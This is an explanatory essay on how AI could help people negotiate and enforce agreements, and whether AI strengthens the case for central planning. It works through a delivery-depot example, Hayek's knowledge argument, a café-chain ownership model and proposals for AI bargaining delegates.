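# AI-Enabled Coordination and the Central Control of Collective Decisions

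## Coordination problems and what it means for individuals to decide

AI-enabled coordination is the use of artificial intelligence to help people find, negotiate and enforce agreements with each other. Economists have long studied why people fail to reach agreements that would leave all of them better off, and political theorists study who may decide for a group. AI systems can now interview people, draft and compare proposals, negotiate on someone's behalf and check whether the other side keeps to the agreement, all for a fraction of what human labour costs. Many disputes that now end in stalemate might therefore end in a deal. However, the easiest way to coordinate a large group may be to let one authority, which economists call a central planner, gather everyone's information and choose for them. Much of the debate is about whether people can get the benefits of coordination without a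 central planner.

### One depot and a hundred households

A developer wants to open a night delivery depot next to a neighbourhood of 100 households. The depot is worth $600,000 to the developer, but it would bring lorries, reversing alarms and floodlights. The smallest payment for which a household would willingly live with the depot is $2,000 for 80 of the households, $10,000 for another 15, and $40,000 for the 5 nearest the gate. Measured by these payments, the total harm is $160,000 + $150,000 + $200,000 = $510,000.

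Harm of this kind is an externality, a harm or benefit that one person's action imposes on others who had no part in the choice. Since the depot is worth $90,000 more than the harm it does, there is a deal that everyone would prefer to an empty lot. The developer could pay each household the value of its harm plus $450 and keep $45,000. If the lot stays empty because the parties cannot agree on terms, or because the households doubt they will be paid, the result is a coordination failure. In a coordination failure, people end up with an outcome they would all trade for another available one, because they cannot agree on the better outcome or trust each other to keep to it.

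Suppose instead that the developer opens the depot and pays nobody. This is not a coordination failure, because the households could offer at most $510,000 to have the depot closed, and the developer would turn that down. The outcome is still troubling because a hundred households bore the cost and none of them agreed to it. Whether an arrangement captures the $90,000 is a separate question from whether the people it affects consented.

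The good deal might never happen, partly because of transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the people affected, negotiating with them and enforcing what they agreed. The surplus is $900 per household, so a few hours of a lawyer's time on each household could use up all of it.

The rest of the answer is that only the household itself knows its harm with any precision, and it may have reason to misstate it. A flat payment would have to be $40,000 per household to satisfy everyone, or $4 million in total. Payments must therefore differ, which gives every household a reason to exaggerate. If each one claims just $1,000 more than its true harm, the claims total $610,000 and the developer abandons the deal. Where the deal needs every signature, any household can also become a holdout, someone who withholds a needed consent to get a larger payment.

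### Authority, bargain or vote

In most towns a planning authority would settle the matter. It holds the decision right, meaning the recognised authority to settle a given question, and needs nobody else's signature. It does have to read and check documents, which delays decisions, and AI directly reduces both the work and the delay. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) describes a prototype, built by Google DeepMind and the AI firm Faculty, that the British housing ministry began testing in May 2026 with planning officers in Dorset, Camden and Barnet. The prototype analyses an application, identifies the relevant policies and constraints, and helps the officer reach a decision. The ministry wants to cut the time for householder applications, such as those for extensions and conservatories, from eight weeks to four, and its long-term goal is near-instant processing of routine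 decisions. A night depot would be a harder case, but it involves the same sort of paperwork. MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) reports that consultations on local plans can bring in thousands of responses, which planning teams spend weeks reading and sorting before they start the analysis proper.

Reading faster does not help the officer judge whether a household that writes "$40,000" means it. In *Computational foundations of the human world*, Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026) distinguish where the information for a collective decision is held from where the computing takes place. The information is almost always scattered across the population. The computing may happen in one place, as when an election commission counts votes or an auctioneer compares bids, or it may be spread out, as when many separate trades set prices in a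 market. AI gives a planning authority much more computing power at the centre, but that does not settle how much of the scattered information the authority can gather there. Friedrich Hayek's classic argument against central planning was that no single mind ever receives all of it.

When people bargain, information can stay with those who hold it. Ronald Coase argued that if transactions cost nothing, the parties would reach an efficient deal whoever held the legal right at the start. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) name four activities that make transactions costly: learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. They expect that AI agents will be able to do all four at very low marginal cost. In the depot case, each household might have an AI delegate, an AI system that acts for one person. If the delegates cost $50 a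 household, transaction costs would take $5,000 of the $90,000, leaving $85,000 to share.

Making bargaining easier does not stop parties from exaggerating. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026), in which the research group Forethought imagines how such tools might work, acknowledges that a party will sometimes benefit from misstating its position, even to a neutral AI mediator (a system that collects a whole group's views and proposes agreements). Easier bargaining may even help holdouts. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an AI agent can persist through repeated failures with little effort. That persistence is useful when the agent is looking for a plumber, but it does not help the other parties when the agent is holding out for half the surplus.

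The third way is a vote. If the households vote on the depot with no payment, all 100 vote against it and the $90,000 is lost. If the developer offers every household $3,000, the vote is 80 to 20 in favour. The 80 gain $1,000 each, 15 lose $7,000 each and 5 lose $37,000 each. The developer could spend less by offering $2,100 to only 51 households, for a total of $107,100. The depot would then win by two votes, while the other 49 households bear up to $408,000 of harm. This can happen because a majority vote counts every household equally, even though five of them bear 39 percent of the harm.

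AI makes it easier to find out what people want, explain the choice to them and draft something better to vote on. In one of Forethought's sketches, a system interviews between 3 and 300 people, reports their positions back to the group and proposes a next step. If people complain instead of approving it, the system tries again. Today, a group considering the $3,000 offer might get a single ballot and a church hall meeting. With tools like these, it could reject the offer and look for one that treats the five households by the gate decently.

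James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, analyzed how many members of a group should have to agree before the group can act. They treated this as a choice each person makes before knowing which side of future decisions they will be on. Let n be the number who must agree. C(n) is the cost a person expects to bear from decisions that others make against their interests. It falls as n rises and reaches zero at unanimity, because nobody willingly consents to an uncompensated loss. D(n) is the cost of reaching agreement, and it rises with n. The best rule sets n to minimize C(n) + D(n).

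Lowering the cost of agreement can move that point. As an illustration, take a group of 100 and let C(n) = 100 − n and D(n) = n²/100. The sum is smallest at n = 50, half the group. If the cost of agreement is halved, so that D(n) = n²/200, the sum is smallest at n = 100, or everybody. On this reasoning, AI could make it sensible to ask for far more people's consent than any modern institution does. This encouraging result depends heavily on the shape of D. Buchanan and Tullock thought agreement costs had two sources. When n is low, the costs are mostly the labour of putting a bargain together, since the group can replace anyone who asks too much. Close to unanimity, each voter holds "a monopoly of an essential resource", their own consent, and costs rise sharply as people bargain strategically. AI plainly reduces the labour, but whether it reduces the strategic costs depends on the rules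 under which people bargain.

Their analysis also explains why the depot is an awkward case. They thought a person would accept a rule well short of unanimity for most public services. But when a decision alters someone's property rights, the expected loss stays high until nearly everyone must agree, so a sensible person might prefer no collective decision to one made by a bare majority. In their example, a zoning board that wants to change the permitted use of a plot may need the consent of almost all the neighbouring owners.

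AI also makes refusing easier. Planning Portal's *Planning news* (2025) reports that residents in England can pay for tools that produce policy-backed objections to a planning application in minutes, some with speeches and videos for the committee. *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (Duck, 2026) describes developers using AI to draft planning statements and authorities using it to process cases. Planning officers will spend some of the reading time that AI saves them on additional submissions.

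### Having the last word

A final decision-maker is a person whose informed consent, vote, refusal or withdrawal settles the matter in practice. The designers of almost any system with an "approve" button could claim that its users are final decision-makers, so it helps to break the definition into parts that an outsider could check.

| Part | What to check in the depot case | How it can be empty |
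|---|---|---|
| Supplying one's own input | Did the household state its own harm and its own conditions? | A model guessed the harm from house prices |
| Approving the result | Did the household see the final terms before they bound it? | It approved only an instruction to "get a good deal" |
| Refusing | What happens to the household if it says no? | The depot opens anyway and the household gets nothing |
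| Withdrawing later | Until when can it leave, and at what price? | Leaving costs more than putting up with any terms |
| Understanding | Does it know how many lorries, at what hours, for how many years? | The summary left out the hours |

The ability to refuse is the hardest of these to provide when there is an externality. Someone who dislikes an ordinary contract can stay out of it while others sign, but a household that turns down the developer's money still has to live with the noise. Its refusal must therefore either stop the depot for everyone, which creates holdouts, or trigger guaranteed compensation, in an amount somebody else has to set. The household that voted against the $3,000 offer had input and may have understood the offer perfectly, but the depot came anyway because the group made the final decision.

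Withdrawal raises a different problem, because the developer will build only if the permission will last. A household that could cancel it a year later could demand almost anything. Many of the gains from coordination consist of promises, which are worth less to others the more freely people can leave. A workable right to withdraw therefore needs limits, such as a deadline before construction starts or a review date with known grounds for reopening the deal.

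Understanding and approval both take attention, which is what delegation saves. Shahidi and colleagues contrast selling a house with buying one. A seller cares mainly about price and speed, so an agent needs to learn little. A buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the school, and small errors in reporting them can spread. A household living near a depot is more like the buyer. A delegate can go wrong because the person never managed to say what mattered, or because it misread what the person did say. It must also learn when to act and when to ask. In Forethought's sketch, delegates check with the person when a question is important enough and the delegates are unsure of the answer. That seems sensible, but somebody has to set the threshold. If the household doesn't set it, the operator does, meaning the company, agency or group that runs the system and can change how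 it works.

This is the distinction that *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, "the effective control over decisions". A manager who always signs what a better-informed subordinate proposes has formal authority but little real authority.

Planning officers with an AI tool could end up in the manager's position. MHCLG promises that the officer "remains the key decision maker" and that a human will always take part in the process. This gives the officer formal control, but effective control depends on daily practice, and a target of near-instant decisions leaves little time to disagree with the tool's draft. One could measure this by giving officers the same application with drafts that lean in opposite directions and counting how often the decision follows the draft. If it nearly always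 does, the tool and its operator effectively control the routine cases. An officer who sometimes overrules a weak draft for good reasons is still in charge, even if most drafts go through unchanged.

The same test applies to a household that approves whatever its delegate agrees to, and it changes how one should measure control across the whole neighbourhood. Control becomes more concentrated when fewer people or bodies have to agree to settle a collective decision. The depot needs 101 agreements if every household must sign, counting the developer's, but only 52 under a majority vote and two if a planning authority decides. Suppose that all 100 households must sign, but they all use delegates from one company and approve the recommendations without reading them. The decision still formally requires 101 agreements, but in practice it may require only two, the company's and the developer's.

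### When nobody chooses

A neighbourhood that handles its depot badly loses $90,000 or some sleep. Coordination failures between larger groups can set the direction of whole societies. For example, fifty towns competing for depots could each relax their night-noise rules a little to keep up with the others, until all fifty are loud and none has gained an advantage, even though no town chose that outcome.

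Guive Assadi (2023), in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the large-scale version an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have picked. His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced, yet over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, and humanity never had a way to decide collectively whether this should happen.

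Assadi sees three conditions that might prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that pay off in competition but that people do not want. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same by agreement. Examples are the campaign to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer and, on a small scale, the Turkish fishers studied by Elinor Ostrom, who shared out their fishing spots without an outside ruler. Finally, defence might become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors, as some remote islanders kept their way of life until ships could reach them. He adds that even rational parties miss good agreements when they lack shared information about each other's positions or cannot bind themselves to keep a promise, and the depot has both problems on a small scale.

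If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent, its probability has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi offers no figures of his own. Somebody who puts each factor at one half must accept at least a 12.5 percent chance, and getting below 1 percent takes roughly 80 percent confidence that each condition will hold if the earlier ones fail. (Assadi would scale the result down for the chance that humanity dies out first.)

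The condition is the weak point of this argument. Many practices that look like competitive handicaps survive today, such as restricting nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels. Assadi answers that the present may be unusual, because incomes are far above subsistence and technology changes too quickly for selection to catch up with any one way of doing things. If growth and invention slow down, competitive pressure could return. The bound is therefore fairly persuasive over many centuries but much less so over the next few decades.

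World government is the most obvious of the three remedies and also the most frightening. A global tyranny might last because it would have no outside world to be compared with or fall behind. Assadi suggests that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising.

In *On the emergence of history's reins*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D start from a similar picture and ask what it would take for deliberate choice to prevail. They think people are kept from steering history now because they understand the long run poorly, care mostly about the short run, and coordinate badly. If a person or coalition with enough power overcame all three obstacles, deliberate steering could become the dominant force in history and control which new forces arise after it. They call this shift the Choice Transition, and their best guess is that it is very likely to happen at some point. AI might make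 it happen sooner by improving foresight and making agreements easier to reach and keep.

They insist that the transition need not involve a single decision-maker. Many people with different preferences could go through it together if they were good at foreseeing problems and agreeing to avoid them, while individuals still made most decisions for themselves. A liberal democracy with a sufficiently well-informed electorate would qualify.

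*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its position and to control the main features of its territory. A singleton solves global coordination problems by definition, but a bad one ruins everything at once, because "all the eggs are in one basket." A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world republic, and a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else might also qualify. The concept differs from a Choice Transition, because a world could go through one with some of its internal disputes unsolved, and a singleton might have no interest in the long run. A singleton could also need the agreement of many people or few before it acts.

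Many choosers could steer together, but that doesn't make it likely. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D expect decentralised steering to face extra hurdles, because people with varied preferences are harder to keep on one course and their interactions are harder to predict. They also give reasons why AI might centralise power. Workers could lose leverage over elites if nobody needs their labour, a leading AI project might pull far ahead of everyone else, and a small group with advanced AI could manage a large domain without deputies it has to trust. Their last reason is the most uncomfortable for anyone hopeful about coordination tools. If AI becomes very good at learning and combining what people want, people may happily give their leaders much more power, confident that the system will take their wishes into account. Each household near the depot might do the same with a planner that had always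 correctly guessed the harm to it. The planner would still consider the household's input, but might not have to accept its refusal.

These arguments are about what is possible. Smaller cases can help show which gains from coordination require reducing the number of people who must agree, and which are available while everyone keeps a real power to refuse. For the depot, this means asking how much of the $90,000 any arrangement captures and whose agreement it actually needed.

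## How AI strengthens the case for central control

The best-known objection to central planning, which concerns what a planner can know, grew out of a dispute about socialism. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that nobody could rationally run an economy in which the state owned all the factories and machines. These goods would never be traded in a market, so they would have no genuine prices. Without prices, a planner could not tell whether a tonne of steel was more useful in a bridge or a lathe. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. In Lange's version, the board posts a price for every good, raises it when there is a shortage and lowers it when there is a surplus, and state factory managers adjust to the posted prices. Fernández Salguero (2026) points out in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational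 Planning* that this procedure was already a kind of algorithm.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the argument away from calculation. He granted that if somebody had all the data about what people want and what means are available, finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic, but he objected that nobody has the data. They exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by many people. He meant knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place, such as that a machine is standing idle this week or that a ship is about to sail half empty, rather than scientific knowledge, which a board of experts might hold. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central board, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. The knowledge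 also goes out of date as circumstances change.

Economists often add that much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but cannot easily put it into words. Hayek does not use the term, but he stresses how much of any job people learn only after their training. The scattered knowledge he describes includes the relative importance of people's ends as well as facts about idle machines. He thought society could use what a person knows only by leaving the decision to that person or making it with their "active coöperation".

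Local people need information from elsewhere too, and Hayek thought prices delivered it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users everywhere economise without knowing why. He therefore framed the choice between planning and competition as a practical comparison. Is it easier to bring everyone's knowledge to one authority, or to bring each individual the little extra they need to fit their plans to everyone else's? AI makes both easier. (Prices don't settle the depot case, because no market sets a price for a quiet night beside that particular gate. Hayek's reason for leaving the decision with the people who hold the knowledge still applies.)

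### Headquarters and the café managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, use an economic model of ownership to argue that the flow of knowledge towards the centre will usually matter more. Their argument is about AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do.

One example is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers, where either headquarters or the local manager can own each café. The parties first agree on who owns what. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning a neighbourhood's tastes. Finally, the cafés earn money and the parties divide it by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Under this rule, each party receives the amount it adds when it joins the others, averaged over every possible order of joining. A manager who could do well without headquarters gets a larger share, and so has more reason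 to make an effort.

The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier λ, which is at least 1, is the factor by which effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of only one. Local autonomy α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a manager's productivity that she keeps if she owns her café and runs it without headquarters.

Of the six possible orders of arrival, a manager comes before headquarters in three. She comes right after headquarters, with the other manager still missing, in one. In the remaining two everyone else is already there, and ownership makes no difference. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager has nothing to work with until headquarters arrives, so the part of her incentive that depends on ownership is λ/6. If she owns her café, it is 1/6 + α/2. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

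λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't, so central ownership yields the larger surplus above this threshold. It may also do so below the threshold if headquarters' effort matters enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's problem. Suppose a café is useless to anyone who lacks knowledge of its neighbourhood, and only the local manager can hold that knowledge. When headquarters works with one manager, it then gains nothing from owning the other café. The multiplier λ drops out, and local ownership yields more surplus however valuable coordination would have been. But if AI can turn the manager's knowledge into data that headquarters can store and copy, λ matters again and the condition above applies. Their example is Walmart, whose headquarters can use sales data from every till to learn things about local demand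 that only a shopkeeper once knew.

The other limit on the centre is how much it can take in. With N managers, and a headquarters able to process K of their cafés, a sufficient condition for central ownership to yield more is

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For ten cafés the thresholds are:

| Cafés that headquarters can process (K) | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.00 | 8.06 | 11.11 |
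| 5 | 2.00 | 3.22 | 4.44 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 2.01 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 2.22 |

At α = 0.5, if headquarters can process five of its ten cafés, central control is justified only when coordination makes effort at least 3.22 times as productive. If AI lets headquarters process all ten, the threshold falls to 1.61. The size of the chain hardly matters as long as headquarters can process every café. With a hundred cafés, the threshold is 1.51.

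The formula probably exaggerates how much capacity matters. Its equations assume that a café headquarters owns but cannot process adds nothing when headquarters and the café's manager work as a pair, but a neglected branch of a real chain still sells coffee. If the café kept its uncoordinated value, the same derivation would give λ > 1 + (N/K) × α(N + 1)/(N − 1), and the threshold at K = 5 would be 2.22 instead of 3.22. Central ownership would then have been easier to justify before AI, and extra capacity would make less difference.

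### From cookie shops to chatbots

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. One of their examples is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which ran its shops through a central expert system in the 1980s. The system used live forecasts of customer traffic to set when each shop should mix dough, which cookies to push and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began connecting its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991, its software generated each store's orders automatically, and central managers decided what the store would stock.

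American retail as a whole has also become more concentrated. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 percent of the sector's sales in the 1970s and have over 40 percent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017.

Nearly all of this happened before modern AI. The cookie system is about four decades old, and the figures for small retailers stop five years before ChatGPT appeared. Headquarters did take decisions away from shops once computers gave them the information, which supports the mechanism but doesn't show whether language models are having the same effect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's only example of a language model making all the key decisions is Anthropic's Project Vend, a small shop that failed to make a profit.

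*Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, a US Census Bureau working paper on more than 25,000 factories, comes closer to measuring autonomy. Headquarters usually decided which data a plant should gather, and this was associated with less delegation of decisions. The data come from 2010 and 2015, so they also predate generative AI.

More recent evidence suggests that AI adoption no longer goes with rising market concentration. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, measure an industry's use of AI by the share of its job adverts that ask for AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, a one-standard-deviation increase in that share went with a rise of about 30 percent in a standard index of concentration. Between 2019 and 2025 the relationship was practically zero, even though firms were adopting AI much faster.

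Their explanation is that adopting AI has a fixed cost, which large firms can afford first. As AI gets cheaper, these early users take market share from other firms. Later, small firms adopt it and win some of that share back. In their model, concentration peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI, and the United States has recently passed that point. The evidence consists of correlations among industries and doesn't show that competition has increased. Markups, which measure how far prices exceed costs, rose with AI use in both periods.

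Large firms are still more likely to use AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that the 18 percent of American firms using AI in some business function around the start of 2026 accounted for 32 percent of employment. According to *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), public companies in the top 5 percent of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt the business version of ChatGPT, though larger adopters used it less per employee.

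In *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, Kim and Kang (2026) found a sharp rise in new ventures, led by solo founders, while teams continued to dominate the top of the rankings. *The Headless Firm* (2026) offers a theory that fits this mixed result. AI helps a large firm supervise its people, but it also requires the firm to keep rewriting its internal systems to keep up with new knowledge. Large firms should therefore do better where knowledge changes slowly, and small firms where it changes quickly.

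None of these studies measures which decisions a branch manager may make without approval. The closest recent data are on who uses AI. Using a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 American employees, Makridis found in *The Organizational Transmission of AI* that by early 2026 a little over 40 percent of senior leaders used AI frequently, roughly twice the share among employees without a managerial role. Leaders who know more can centralise more, but Bonney and colleagues also found workers taking up AI in firms that had not adopted it. It may be too early to see much, since more than 80 percent of the firms surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI had had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years.

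Block, the payments firm that Jack Dorsey runs, is trying to build something like the headquarters in the model. *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, by Dorsey and Botha, describes a plan to replace the firm's middle managers with an AI "world model". It would keep a continuously updated picture of the company, built from its recorded discussions, code and plans, and another of its customers, built from their transactions. Munis (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the essay appeared weeks after Dorsey cut the staff by 40 percent.

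Dorsey and Botha argue that this will give ordinary employees more freedom to act, because the system will tell them what they used to learn from a manager. That is possible, since a company can centralize information without centralizing decisions. In one of their examples, however, the system notices that a restaurant will soon be short of cash and puts together a loan without a product manager deciding that such a loan should exist. The restaurant can still turn the loan down, but employees no longer take part in deciding whether to offer it.

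### Which decisions might stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give several reasons why some control may stay local. AI systems learn well from common situations but can fail in rare ones, for which little data exists. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to act by itself. Even contracts between AI agents will leave gaps, and somebody close to the problem may need the authority to act when something unforeseen happens. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI and communications improve. That is a reasonable expectation for rare situations, but gaps in contracts may last longer because, as they note, AI agents will create new contingencies that nobody has provided for.

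Better technology does not weaken the other two reasons they give, law and human preference. Competition authorities can block mergers. Legislators can require human oversight in medicine or criminal justice, or require firms to let customers move their data to a rival. People may also want a human judge to pass sentence even if a machine would pass the same one. Someone who values deciding for herself loses something when headquarters decides for her. In the model, surplus includes only what the parties produce, so the comparison of λ with α leaves out this loss.

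Goldfarb objects in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published response to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, that knowledge can also move from the centre to local operators. In a franchise, headquarters holds most of the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while local staff follow a manual. An AI system that made this expertise available to everyone would let a restaurant owner forecast demand and manage stock without a parent company, which would raise α in the model.

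Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this reasoning can hold, but they expect central control to win wherever coordination matters enough. Their formula supports this up to a point. Even if every manager could do entirely without headquarters, α could go no higher than 1, and a headquarters able to process all ten cafés would need a λ of only 2.22. The argument for decentralisation is much stronger if the managers can also work with each other.

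### If the managers could deal with each other

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that a manager can work alone, with headquarters, or with everybody, but that two managers can never form a coalition without headquarters. This may be a fair description of a café chain, but it describes neighbours poorly, because they can talk to each other directly. It also excludes coordination without a central party, which AI could make much easier.

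Relaxing the assumption changes the result. In the case with two managers, let μ be the factor by which working together multiplies what each could achieve alone with her own café. The same derivation now gives

λ > 1 + α(2 + μ)

If working together adds nothing, μ = 1 and the threshold for λ is the original 1 + 3α. If AI lets the managers coordinate with each other as well as headquarters could coordinate them, μ = λ and the condition becomes λ > (1 + 2α)/(1 − α). At α = 0.5, this raises the threshold from 2.5 to 4. The threshold grows without limit as α approaches 1, so however valuable coordination is, the managers would work harder as owners when α is close enough to 1. Headquarters would still invest more if it owned the cafés, so central ownership could be better in some cases, but a large λ would no longer guarantee it.

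The obvious objection to coordinating without a hub is that it takes too many conversations. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that a hub needs only n links to connect n parties, while full decentralisation needs n(n − 1). For the hundred households near the depot, that is 100 links against 9,900. Counting each pair of neighbours once instead of twice reduces the second number to 4,950, which is still about fifty times as many.

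When AI makes each link cheaper, the total cost falls, although the ratio stays the same. Suppose a link costs $100 in time and fees. A hub would cost $10,000, and linking every pair of households would cost $495,000, far more than the $90,000 at stake. At $1 a link, the hub would cost $100 and linking every pair would cost $4,950, which the households could easily afford. Few neighbourhoods would need every pair to negotiate. The five households by the gate could agree on a common position, and a family at the far end of the street might not need to speak to anyone.

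Central communication also doesn't require central ownership. Goldfarb gives the examples of Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provide logistics, payments and analytics to many small sellers who make their own business decisions. A hub like this keeps most of the reduction in communication links. But its operator can punish a party by cutting it off from the entire network, whereas a neighbour can withhold only her own cooperation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count this power among the advantages of a hub. Séb Krier, a policy researcher, trusts direct dealing more and expects AI delegates to make bargaining easy enough to weaken the case for a planner.

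### A surplus nobody agreed to

The café managers are in a much better position than the households. At the start of the model, all parties agree on who will own the cafés, so any central ownership has everyone's consent. They then always reach a deal and share the full proceeds, whoever the owner is, so holdouts and distrust never prevent a bargain. Ownership matters only because it changes how hard people work before the deal. The model therefore shows when people would do well to hand their assets to a headquarters, but not that an authority may take over a decision from people who never agreed, or that it would rescue a deal they had failed to make. Goldfarb also has doubts about using this model to draw conclusions about command economies.

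A planning authority could use AI to estimate each household's harm, approve the depot and order the developer to pay each household the estimate plus $450. For two of the five households by the gate, whose true harm is $40,000 each, the AI might estimate $30,000 and $50,000. The errors would cancel out, so the developer would pay the right total. The depot would open and society would gain the whole $90,000, so nothing would have gone wrong by the measure Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use. But one household would have lost $9,550 without being able to refuse.

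Computer simulations can hide the same problem. Fernández Salguero examines one in which a planner outperforms a simulated market in every world tested, but he explains why this does not prove that planning is better. On an index of welfare loss, where lower is better, the planner averages 0.10 and the market 0.31. The planner uses the full table of which industries supply which, while the firms do not. In a typical world, about 41 percent of industries have no firm in the market. The index also includes violations of people's rights, but the program fixes these at zero for the planner, so the comparison leaves out one of the main objections to central planning.

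More data would help a planner make fewer mistakes like the one at the gate, but data about harm is hard to get. Headquarters can read a café's stock from its till without anyone's cooperation and with little chance of anyone lying, whereas a household asked about its harm can exaggerate. Dorsey and Botha prefer transactions to questionnaires because "people lie on surveys" while their spending shows what they really do. A planner could likewise get a decent estimate of the average harm by studying house prices near existing depots, or how people sleep beside busy roads. The estimate would be less reliable for the night nurse who sleeps by day, or for the family that bought its house for the dark garden. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that people's preferences are a form of knowledge that machines may never learn perfectly, especially when those preferences are unusual.

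Preferences also differ from stock levels in that a household may have no settled figure for its harm until it has to choose, and the figure may change while it is choosing. Better measurement does not fix this. Someone who wants $40,000 to put up with the depot may accept $15,000 after learning that the lorries could use the far entrance. Another may start at $2,000 and want far more after a weekend next to a similar depot. Talking to neighbours can raise or lower the figure, and so can a proposal made after the planner collected its data.

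A sufficiently good model might also predict these changes of mind. It could simulate what each household would want after seeing the plans, sleeping near a depot and arguing with the neighbours. If the predictions were accurate, the planner would have much of the knowledge that Hayek thought it could never gather. But the planner could check them directly only by showing the household the actual proposal and asking. If it went ahead despite a refusal, it would be replacing the household's decision with its own prediction. Treating the answer as binding would restore the household's power to refuse, and therefore to hold out for more.

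## Bargaining between people through AI delegates

Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, the legal right determines who pays, but the land goes to its more valuable use either way. Suppose a single family would accept the depot for $40,000, and the depot is worth $60,000 to the developer. If the law gives the family a right to quiet, the developer can buy its consent for an amount between those figures, and the depot opens. If the law allows the noise, the family could offer at most $40,000 to keep the depot away, so the developer refuses and the depot still opens. If the depot were worth only $30,000 to the developer, it would stay closed under either law.

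Bargaining costs a lot in practice. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that this cost has always been the main justification for central planning. Where neighbours could not afford to strike a deal, governments issued blunt rules instead. Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, expects that an AI delegate might do for pennies what costs $10,000 in legal fees today.

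### Prices instead of bans

In Krier's scheme, everyone has a delegate that learns what they care about through many conversations and updates as their preferences change. It might record that its user tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. If a family has a child with asthma, its delegate broadcasts a high price for diesel lorries entering the street. A lorry's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour, then either pays the residents or reroutes the lorry. If a neighbour in labour needs a clear road to the hospital, all the delegates drop their prices. Krier also imagines the delegates of 10,000 residents forming a coalition "in a nanosecond" and naming one price for a factory's extra emissions. Automated payments would settle most deals, with courts as a backstop.

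Krier does not want to price everything. The state would still forbid anything as dangerous as an engineered pathogen, and people would have equal votes on what he calls community values, such as neighbourhood character. (The line is hard to draw. One of his main examples of pricing is a developer who wants to put an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood.)

The lorry is a favourable case because it can take another street. A delegate that asks too much loses the fee to the next street, so it has some reason to ask for a realistic amount. The households near the depot don't compete with each other in this way, because the developer needs all of them.

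Bargaining also fails when it leaves out the parties who are harmed. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce spending on other firms' products. A delegate for each worker could negotiate with the employer, but the harm falls on other firms, which are not part of that negotiation. The firms could try to bargain with each other, but none can verify how much its rivals have automated. The paper notes that Coase accepted that private bargaining breaks down when very many parties are involved.

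### The bargaining club at the depot

Signing up a hundred households one at a time encourages them to hold out, even if each household's harm is public knowledge. Suppose 99 households have each agreed to accept the value of their harm plus $450 if the depot opens. The last household can then demand its own harm plus almost $45,450 before the developer would walk away, so every household would like to sign last.

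Krier's remedy is a bargaining club. Each household privately enters the smallest payment it would accept, and the software combines these minimums into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer for the developer. The deal binds every household or none, so nobody can sign last. This is an improvement, and delegates could run the club in seconds.

Krier also claims that households in the club do best by reporting their minimums honestly. His reasoning is that a household that inflates its minimum risks making the deal fail, and that if the deal goes through, inflating doesn't increase anyone's payment because everyone receives a "common clearing price". Whether he is right depends on how the club turns minimums into payments, which he does not specify.

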